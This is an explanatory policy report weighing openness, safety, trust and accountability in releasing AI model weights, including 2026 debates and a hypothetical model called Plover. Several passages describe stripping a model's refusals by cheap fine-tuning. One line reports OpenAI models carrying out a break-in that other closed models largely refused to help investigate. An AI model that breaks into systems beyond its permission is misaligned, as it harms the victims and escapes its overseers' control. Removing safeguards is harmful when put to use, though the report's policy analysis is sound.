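# Openness, Safety and Trust in AI Policy: Where the Principles Conflict and How Regulators Weigh Them

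## What openness, safety, trust and accountability mean in AI policy, and where they conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, standards and official guidance by which governments try to shape how companies and public bodies build and use AI. Governments want AI to be open, meaning roughly that people outside the company that built a system can study and use it. They also want it to be safe, and they want people to trust it, or at least have good reason to. Finally, they want somebody to be accountable for it, so that a person whom a system harms knows where to go for an explanation. Official texts often name all four goals in one sentence, and many systems can meet them all. The goals conflict most sharply over whether the developer of a powerful model may publish its weights.

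A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system such as a chatbot, and its weights are the numbers set during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A developer that publishes them permanently gives away what it spent that money to make, including to people it would have refused as customers.

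Publishing model weights is nonetheless common. *AI Openness* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found that about 55% of the models cloud companies offered commercially in April 2025 were open-weight, which means that anyone could download the weights. The figure does not measure how much people use each model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all released open-weight models. It is less clear how far these models trail the best closed ones, which run only on computers that the developer controls or approves. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* (2026) cites an average lag of three months, while Bengio and colleagues show one of about a year, although both figures come from the same research group, Epoch AI.

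### The parts of a model and the degrees of release

The word "open" came to AI from software. Open-source software lets anyone read, alter and share its source code, the instructions that programmers write, and that code is nearly all a programmer needs. No single part of an AI model is equivalent, which is why the OECD calls the term "open-source AI" a misleading legacy. "Source code" could mean the code that trains the model or the code that runs it, and a developer can publish either without the other. The model's weights are neither kind of code, because they are produced by running the training code on data.

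The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, lists 17 parts of a complete release, which the OECD groups under code, data and documentation. What an outsider can do depends on which parts the developer releases. With the weights, a description of the model's architecture and some code to run it, a downstream developer (a person or firm that builds on someone else's model) can use the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. If the original developer doesn't release the running code, a competent programmer or a chatbot can write a substitute. Training code without weights is much less useful, because few organisations have the computers to repeat the training. Researchers need the training data to look for errors, bias or private information at their source. Documentation includes test results and the "model card", a short account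 of what the model is for and where it fails, and is probably the only part that most people outside the field can read.

Nobel and colleagues, two law professors and an electrical engineer, divide AI systems further, into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, which they call "differential openness", and opening any one of them may serve one public goal while damaging another. On this account, openness is valuable only for its effects. Nobel and colleagues also worry about the practical consequences of treating AI as only "open" or "closed". Governments once tried to restrict narrow kinds of software, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software as such.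 In AI, people who hold this binary view have already proposed rules that some open releases could not satisfy, including a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

They also complain that American policy documents deal almost entirely with weights. That is a fair description, but the documents focus on weights because they are the only component that gives an outsider a working model. Starting from the weights therefore works well enough for a policy on misuse, but not for one on accountability, because an investigator can learn almost nothing from them about which data the developer chose or which tests it skipped.

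Developers also choose how much access to give people to their models. Bengio and colleagues set out seven degrees. The most closed is a model that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. The next three are models that people can use only through an app, models that other software can call through a programming interface, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, and models that customers can also fine-tune through such an interface, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. In all four, the developer keeps the weights. In the fifth, people can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. In the last two, developers also release data and code, either under a licence that restricts use, as with BLOOM from the research collaboration BigScience, or without such restrictions.

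This scale ranks only what a developer releases. The developer can separately choose who receives it. Under staged access, a developer gives a model to vetted users first and may later give it to others. The OECD distinguishes "gated" downloads, which are limited to certain users, from downloads open to everyone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

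### Open source and open weights

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has made the best-known attempt to define open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone may use an open-source AI system for any purpose, and may study, modify and share it. People need certain materials to exercise these freedoms, so the Initiative requires developers to publish the weights and other parameters, along with the complete code used to train and run the system. Developers must also give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

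The last requirement does not require developers to release all the data, and some people in the open-source movement object that nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing patient records, and would reduce it to a tiny niche. Developers must still share the data they lawfully can, say where to get any other data that is available, and describe in detail the data that cannot be shared.

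Open weights meet only one of the three requirements. According to the Open Source Initiative's comparison, open-weight developers typically withhold the training code and dataset, and disclose the make-up of the data partly or not at all. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more harshly that open-weight models benefit from open source's reputation but offer few of its advantages, since users can run them and train them a little further but cannot see how they were made. When volunteers tested the Initiative's definition on existing models, a handful of research models passed, including Pythia and OLMo, but Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

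Even the models that pass remain hard to understand. The Initiative itself concedes that large language models often develop their behaviour in unpredictable and inexplicable ways, and that their own makers find the training hard to repeat. A patient reader can work out what an ordinary program will do from its source code, but not what a model will do from its full training data and code, although these make it much easier to find out why a particular fault arose.

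In 2026, the G7's digital ministers offered a compromise vocabulary, a non-binding typology with four labels. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run the model, under a licence that limits use. "Open Weights AI" comes with the same material but without those limits. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and either the data or, where the data cannot be shared, a full description of them. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes all the data. These labels do not quite match common usage. Bengio and colleagues call Llama open-weight while noting that Meta's licence is restrictive, so under the G7's typology it would be "Weights Available AI". The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition.

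The freedom to use a system "for any purpose" conflicts with safety. A developer that forbids using its model to build weapons has not released open-source AI by the Initiative's definition. BLOOM, which has use restrictions, is a similar case. The volunteers judged that it would probably meet the definition if BigScience changed its legal terms. The Initiative says that it neither enforces nor hinders responsible development, and that regulation is a separate conversation. This is a reasonable position for a body that approves licences, but it means that nobody can infer anything about a model's safety from the label "open source".

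### Safety: accidents, misuse and theft

"Safety" covers at least three problems, and publishing a model's weights affects each differently. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malfunction or malicious use. They define security separately, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks.

An accident, or malfunction, is a failure in which the system does something that neither its developer nor its user intended. Openness can help uncover faults because more people can test an open-weight model, and they can do so without asking permission, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee that they will find them. But faults are harder to fix in an open-weight model, because its developer can only offer a corrected version and hope that people install it, whereas the developer of a closed model can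 correct a fault for every user at once.

Misuse is deliberate harm by a user, such as fraud, sexual images of real people made without their consent, attacks on computer networks, and possibly getting help with biological or chemical weapons. Developers try to prevent it by training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring, and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. This is undisputed, but people disagree on the empirical question of a release's "marginal risk", which is how much danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow.

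Only developers that want to keep their model's weights private need to worry about securing them. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything that a downloader of an open one can, and the stolen model is likely to be more capable. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but the best-equipped attackers might well get past the defences of AI data centres. A developer therefore controls a closed model only as long as its security holds. Publishing the weights removes this problem by giving up that control. However, a person who downloads a model from a public site may receive a copy that somebody has tampered with, and the G7 ministers list supply-chain risks of this general sort among the drawbacks of openness.

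### Trust and accountability

Trust is the vaguest of the four words. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which member governments revised in 2024, describes trust as a condition for the spread of digital technology and the trustworthiness of AI systems as a key factor in whether people adopt them. People may trust a system more or less than it deserves, so a government that only raises public trust does not necessarily help anyone.

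The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats safety and accountability as parts of trustworthiness. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. Openness is not on the list, and the closest characteristic to it is transparency. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can show where they lie but does not settle how to resolve them.

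NIST's list describes systems. Disputes about openness involve trust in at least four different objects, each of which calls for its own evidence:

- The system. Does the model work as its developer claims, and does it fail in tolerable ways? Tests and inspection bear on this, and open weights make both easier for outsiders.
- The developer. Did the company run the tests that it reports, and will it keep its safeguards in place when they cost it money? With a closed model nearly everything depends on this. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such undertakings remain voluntary.
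- The vetted user. Will the hospital or laboratory that received early access keep to its terms and guard what it received? Staged access depends on the answer. With open weights the question does not arise, since nobody vets anyone.
- The supplier's country. Could a foreign government cut off a service, read the data that pass through it, or influence how a company trains its models?

The last of these has grown more pressing with the success of Chinese open-weight models, and openness addresses only part of it. According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, a news summary of a later OECD paper, running a model locally helps governments keep control of sensitive data and depend less on outside suppliers. A ministry that has downloaded the weights no longer has to fear that someone abroad will switch the service off. But it still has to trust the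 developer about what went into the training data, because it can learn little about that from the weights.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct, accept outside checks and answer for harm. The OECD asks those who build and operate AI to take responsibility, according to their roles, for whether it works properly, and to keep records of data, processes and decisions so that others can trace what happened. NIST adds that accountability requires transparency.

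Publishing a model's weights satisfies only part of the OECD's transparency principle and does not by itself make a developer accountable. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's policy site, treats open weights as an expression of that principle because independent experts can examine them. But the principle also calls for plain information that lets affected people understand a decision and challenge it. Someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected cannot get that information from a file of several hundred billion numbers. A closed developer that publishes its test results, admits auditors and explains its decisions may be more transparent in this sense than an open-weight developer that publishes only the weights.

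### One model, four releases

The basic conflict follows from who holds a model's weights. If the developer keeps them, every request passes through computers that it controls or approves, so it can monitor use, block abusers, correct a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. The same control means that outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. They must trust the developer, or an auditor it has let in, about its data, tests and monitoring.

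If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines, test it without permission and adapt it to their needs. Their requests no longer reach the developer, so it cannot see or stop misuse. It also cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop many casual abusers, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep using it and pass it on. The developer can correct and withdraw a model because it alone holds the weights, which is also why outsiders have to take its word about the model. It cannot fully end that dependence without giving up some of that control.

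Suppose a company has trained a language model, Plover, that is good at answering medical questions and finding security flaws in software. Some time after its release, people discover that Plover sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a certain children's medicine, and that a criminal gang is using it to break into company networks.

If Plover is a closed service, the company corrects the dose on its own servers and every user has the correction the same day. It also finds the gang in its logs and closes the accounts. A hospital can check the correction only by asking Plover the same questions again. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to outside firms cannot use Plover. If the company knew about the dosing fault before launching Plover, outsiders will not easily find out.

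Under staged access, the company first admits thirty hospitals and security firms whose identity it has checked. It keeps the weights but lets these users fine-tune Plover and test a version without refusals. With luck, one of the hospitals catches the dosing fault before it reaches the public, and the security firms use the time to repair flaws that the gang would otherwise have exploited. The gang must now get past the vetting or steal a login. The small clinic and the unknown researcher lose out, because they are not on the list and have no say in who is. If the company had sent the weights to the thirty users, the weights could also have leaked from any of them.

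With open weights, a hospital runs Plover in its own building, finds the fault, retrains the model to remove it and publishes the improved version. The company also issues a correction. Neither the hospital nor the company can make anyone install their fixes, and some supplier of clinic software will keep using the old copy. The gang also downloads Plover, removes the refusals and works unobserved.

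Full open source adds the training code and all the data that the company may lawfully share, with a description of the rest. Researchers can trace the wrong dose to a badly scanned table and warn other developers who used it. Anyone with enough money can retrain the model on a corrected table. The gang gains little, since it already had what it wanted from the weights. The company must drop the licence clause against criminal use, because the Open Source Initiative does not permit such restrictions, but the gang was unlikely to obey the clause anyway.

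| Release | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The company; outsiders see only answers and whatever the company discloses | The company | The company, for everyone at once | The company for the model and the service; users for their own misuse |
| Staged access | The company and vetted users, as deeply as it allows | The company; vetted users within agreed limits | The company, provided no copy has left its control | The company, and vetted users whom it can name and hold to a contract |
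| Open weights | Anyone, but only the finished model | Anyone | Nobody completely; hosting sites can delete their copies | The company for the original; for altered versions, unclear |
| Full open source | Anyone, including the code and the data or their description | Anyone; full retraining only for those who can pay | Nobody completely | As with open weights, with better evidence about the company's own choices |

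The last column includes "unclear" because the question is still unsettled. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose. The obvious candidate is the person who modified it, but in the Plover case nobody knows who that is.

### Which principles conflict and which support each other

Openness and safety conflict most directly over misuse, because a developer cannot watch or stop what people do with copies it does not hold. In its revised Recommendation, the OECD asks for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Each hospital can do that for its own copy of Plover, but once the weights are public, nobody can do it for all the copies. For accidents, the two principles are mostly compatible when it comes to finding faults,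 but they conflict when a repair has to reach everyone who needs it.

Openness supports accountability by providing evidence, but it also weakens accountability by increasing the number of people who might be responsible. Which effect is larger depends on what caused the harm. Published data and code make it easier to hold the company to account if the fault lies in the original training, as with Plover's wrong dose, but they make no difference if it lies in what an anonymous stranger did to the model afterwards.

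How openness affects trust depends on who or what is being trusted. Outsiders who can test a model themselves have better grounds for trusting it and less need to trust its developer. Openness does not increase trust in vetted users, because relying on vetting means excluding people who have not been vetted.

Safety and accountability mostly support each other. The logs that let a company catch the gang also let an investigator reconstruct what the company knew and when, if someone can compel the company to produce them. Safety and trust also support each other, except when a developer has good safety reasons for keeping details of a dangerous capability secret. Outsiders who cannot see the details cannot tell that developer from one that is hiding poor work.

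Accountability and trust conflict the least. A hospital does not need much faith in the company's good character if an outside auditor has checked its tests and a court can make it pay for a wrong dose. This is true of both open and closed models, but accountability matters more for closed ones because the hospital has so few other ways to find out what it is relying on.

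## The case for open release by default

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced a language model, Kimi K3, and promised to publish its weights, which it did eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which compares models across many tests. He thought the best open models might now trail the best closed ones by only three to five months.

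The release alarmed parts of the US government. In 2025, officials had considered several ways to discourage American firms from using Chinese models, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked those plans, but K3 revived them. The administration then backed off after pushback from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. As of October, it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

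### The July letter and the interests behind it

Much of that pushback came in an open letter dated 24 July. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google, Amazon and OpenAI signed later. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about safety.

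Most of the signatories stand to gain from cheap and plentiful models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that every open model creates demand for Nvidia's chips, and that Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, wants lower prices. Cloud companies can charge for hosting open models. The benefit to OpenAI and Google is less clear, since both sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared having a government decide which models a company may offer.

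The opponents have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) notes that open models probably undermine the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, adds that academics cheer for open models because their research depends on them. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they do make the length of the signature list weak evidence.

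The position is also older than the letter, and many of its earlier supporters had no models or chips to sell. In 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* collected 1,821 signatures. Some came from companies such as Meta and Mistral, others from the journalist Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They wanted independent research, more help for regulators and lower barriers for new developers, but acknowledged that they disagreed about how to release models. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models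 (Mozilla, 2024).

Mozilla also signed the 2026 letter. The 2023 signatories had presented openness as a route to safety and accountability, but the 2026 signatories wrote mainly about American leadership, competition and the spread of AI through the economy, and did not mention accountability.

### What open weights offer their users

The letter's first argument is that open weights let a start-up, university or public body build on an advanced model without training one or paying a frontier lab for every task. The signatories expect organisations to keep the most capable models for the hardest problems and run smaller, specialised ones for everything else. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, gives the example of Lindy, which sells an AI assistant and replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek's open V4 Flash to save money. Many developers also modify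 open models. By August 2025 they had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. However, few organisations own machines that can run the largest models, such as K3, whose weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Most must rent access to these models from a hosting company.

Renting an open model still differs from buying access to a closed one, because several hosts can offer the same weights. Competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* cites research which estimates that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. However, some customers who did not switch may have had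 good reasons, such as needing a better model.

K3 gives the price argument only modest support so far. On the day the weights came out, seven companies offered the model through a single marketplace, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did. One day's prices are weak evidence, and K3's licence may partly explain them. Willison found that a company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot's model page calls K3 "open-weight", but Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that the company's press release used "open-source". K3 would be "Weights Available AI" in the G7's vocabulary.

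Customers who run a model on their own machines also keep control of their data, without relying on a provider's promise of confidentiality. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that users can keep one version of a model for as long as they like and run it without an internet connection. Some uses require a model that works offline. A search-and-rescue drone cannot wait for a distant data centre to respond, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out, and it needs to keep flying when the connection fails.

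Running a model locally also protects customers if the supplier withdraws it. In June 2026 the US government effectively forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market, and customers who had built products on either had no copy of their own. A company that has downloaded K3 would not face that problem, but it still depends on Moonshot for the next version. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary, one-off events that nobody can plan around. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations therefore cautions Europeans in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that adopting these models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

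The July signatories also repeat the 2023 argument about outside scrutiny, and the Open Source Initiative applies it to the proposed restrictions. It argues that a US ban would leave the Chinese models available elsewhere, while American security researchers and government evaluators would lose the ability to examine them. Supporters also cite Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models in July after closed models had refused much of the work.

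### The danger of concentration

Supporters also worry about a few companies controlling the most capable models. The letter's signatories describe such companies as single points of failure, since a fault, an attack or a change of policy at one would affect everyone who relies on it. Brookings warns of regulatory capture, in which dominant firms help write rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of already attempting this. He calls them a duopoly that wants the government to eliminate its open-source competition.

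The worry extends to ownership. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate their work but can only rent the tools. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly contrasts free yeomen with corporate serfs, but acknowledges that if nobody can take a model away from its user, criminals can keep theirs too.

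Open weights spread the use of a capability much more widely than the power to create it. The AI Frontiers commentator concedes that if progress depends on scale, only a few well-funded firms will be able to build frontier models, and those firms may stop sharing them. Open weights would then still provide valuable protection against losing what people already have, but a few companies would still decide what the next model is like. Open weights also do not always remove single points of failure. For example, a flaw in the original Qwen models could pass into many of the 160,000 models derived from them.

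### What supporters concede, and the rule they propose

The July signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The AI Frontiers commentator goes further and accepts that, other things being equal, an open model is more exposed to misuse than a closed one.

Supporters of open release give several reasons why the risk of misuse does not justify a ban. Attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Closed models can also leak or fail. Foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States forbids its own developers to do. A model is also only one of the things a person needs to cause serious harm. Frank argues that someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs practical skill, materials, equipment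 and access to a laboratory, and that Congress should tighten controls on those. This argument is persuasive to the extent that such controls work, but less so for cyberattacks, where the attacker needs little besides a computer.

Based on these reasons, the AI Frontiers commentator argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default. A regulator should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. Such measures might include banks blocking suspicious payments, software firms repairing security holes, or suppliers checking who buys dangerous chemicals. The regulator would have to weigh proven risks against the benefits of release, using evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. The burden of proof would therefore fall on whoever wants the restriction. American constitutional law may eventually support a similar approach.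 Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

A rule of this kind works well for products that a manufacturer can recall. With model weights, convincing evidence of harm may arrive only after release, when a restriction can achieve much less. As a partial answer, the commentator proposes requiring frontier developers, if necessary, to obtain outside tests before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. This would provide some of the evidence before release, but if the tests were inconclusive, the default would still be to publish. Anyone who thinks a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken delay will want the opposite default.

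Some supporters of open models share part of that concern. Lambert believes that even Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities caused great alarm, would have done relatively little harm as an open-weight release, but he does not expect the same of stronger models. He therefore wants the best models to stay closed for some months before similar open ones appear, to give society time to prepare. The AI Frontiers commentator also opposes heavy restrictions on open models but objects to keeping the best ones closed in this way.

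### How far the comparison with open-source software goes

The July letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. The comparison suggests that openness will also make AI cheaper, safer and more useful. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, tested the comparison in detail and found that it partly holds. Most outsiders can build products on an open-weight model without asking permission, much as they can with Linux, although Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask. A large community can also look for the model's faults.

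The community can do much less about the faults it finds. Open-source programmers improve a project by submitting changes, which its maintainers can check and merge. Intel and AMD, for instance, contribute code to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, and every other user benefits. Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no equivalent, because nobody can confidently predict the effect of a change without studying the training data. Programmers can also "fork" a software project by taking its source code and developing it in a different direction. Someone who has only the weights can fine-tune a model but cannot rebuild it on another design. Nobel and colleagues write that no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data.

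AI has a good deal of software-style exchange, but much of it takes place through published research. Lambert traces part of K3's design to ideas that academics helped develop and several companies then adapted. The Open Source Initiative likewise credits the whole industry to openly shared research and software. This is a strong argument for publishing methods but a weaker one for publishing weights, since a company can publish its methods without its weights.

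The comparison also fails because volunteers can give their time to a software project but cannot donate the hardware and electricity that a frontier model requires. Artzi asks where the money for these will come from.

### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks the state may have to fund open-weight models. The day after K3 was announced, he wrote in a post on X, shared by onusoz (2026), that such models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter further capital spending on AI. He thought one probable result of their dominance would be "full AI communism", in which governments provide AI as public infrastructure. He recalled that, while he was in government, start-ups lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least ten billion dollars, where they could train models and then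 give them away. His objection did not depend on K3 being dangerous, and he said he might accept its level of marginal risk himself, though he expected later models to be noticeably more dangerous.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball from the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that turning AI models into a commodity does not amount to communism. Private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software, which anyone can use without leaving less for others, and no state had to take it over. Linux reproduced many functions of Windows and macOS without destroying investment in computing. It became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business, and companies made their money from the products and services around it. Stout also argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers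 switch, the market has judged the frontier models not worth the extra price.

This argument answers the prediction of communism well, but the point about investment less well. A new capability can be worth far more than it cost and still ruin the company that paid for it, if rivals can offer something similar for free a few months later. This is the usual argument for patents. Lambert, who supports open models, agrees with Ball on this point, explaining that cheaper rivals reduce the closed labs' profits, which leaves less to reinvest, and that investors who expect lower profits provide less new money.

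The problem is worse if the open developer has copied the closed one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by industrial-scale distillation, meaning that it trained the model on Fable's outputs. Ball and Lambert doubt that this explains K3's quality. Stout replies that such copying exploits a closed lab's own service, which the lab should guard better because it can see suspicious accounts and request patterns long before a regulator can. The July signatories also want to keep ordinary distillation legal and deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules.

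Open models can also be funded without a state data centre. Brookings lists hosting, adapting models for particular customers and selling AI agents as sources of revenue, though it concedes that open-weight companies attract far less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot's licence lets it charge the larger hosts. The Manhattan Institute proposes that closed labs receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security and, in return, release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

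Lambert argues that slower investment at the frontier would be a net good. Open models would spread AI through the economy and reduce the dominance of a few labs, while society would have more time to deal with new capabilities. He still wants American companies to keep making the best models, but admits this is not guaranteed.

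## The case for testing before release

Supporters of testing before release would let a developer publish the weights of a capable model only after tests show that its risks are manageable. They argue that some future model might do harm, that nobody can reliably predict which one, and that the developer could not withdraw the weights after publishing them. They can hold this view without thinking that open models usually do harm.

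A developer can correct mistakes in a hosted model by monitoring its use, updating it and banning accounts, but loses these controls when it publishes the weights. The only safeguards that remain are the model's trained refusals, which are weak. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. According to *Beyond the Binary*, users can also damage safeguards by accident through fine-tuning that looks harmless, and standard tests often miss the change.

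The two possible mistakes therefore have very different consequences. If a developer holds back a harmless model, users wait some months for it, and the developer can end the delay at any time, whereas the danger from publishing a harmful model lasts as long as the model remains useful to attackers. This argument is strong only where the worst outcome is very bad. Toh and Jain agree that for less capable models, the benefits of openness outweigh the risks.

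The weakness of safeguards also makes testing harder. A model may pass its tests because it refuses dangerous requests, and someone can then remove the refusals. Testers therefore have to strip the refusals themselves, as an attacker would, train the model further on harmful tasks, and measure what it can then do. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions without refusals have since appeared. OpenAI's test assumed that people would make such versions, so their existence doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong. But such a test measures only what the testers achieved with the methods available at the time, and later users may get more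 out of the same weights.

### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Three days after the industry letter, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and act against their makers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier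 than closed ones in these respects, but he sees no use in forbidding American businesses to run them, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei proposes three measures instead. First, the United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Second, it should act against industrial-scale distillation, which needs far less computing than training a model from scratch and so lets Chinese labs partly evade the chip controls. He thinks distillation can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. Third, all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to establish whether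 open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training" as one possible way to make open-weight models safer.

Amodei agrees with the industry letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Nvidia and the other signatories were slightly more careful, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers.

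Amodei's counterexample is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. In software, a defender with a good model can find a flaw and often repair it before anyone exploits it. The signatories' claim could therefore hold for hacking but not for disease. Frank's argument that Congress should control materials and laboratories rather than models works only if attackers need things that somebody can control, and Amodei's scenario assumes that they will no longer need them.

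The signatories and Amodei also disagree about what should trigger a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants them based on a measurement of what a model can do, made before it has harmed anyone. For an open model, evidence of harm would come too late to keep the weights private.

### Whether the position serves Anthropic

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter had fuelled accusations, including from David Sacks, that it was using safety concerns to defend its business model. Amodei replied in his July statement that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says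 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

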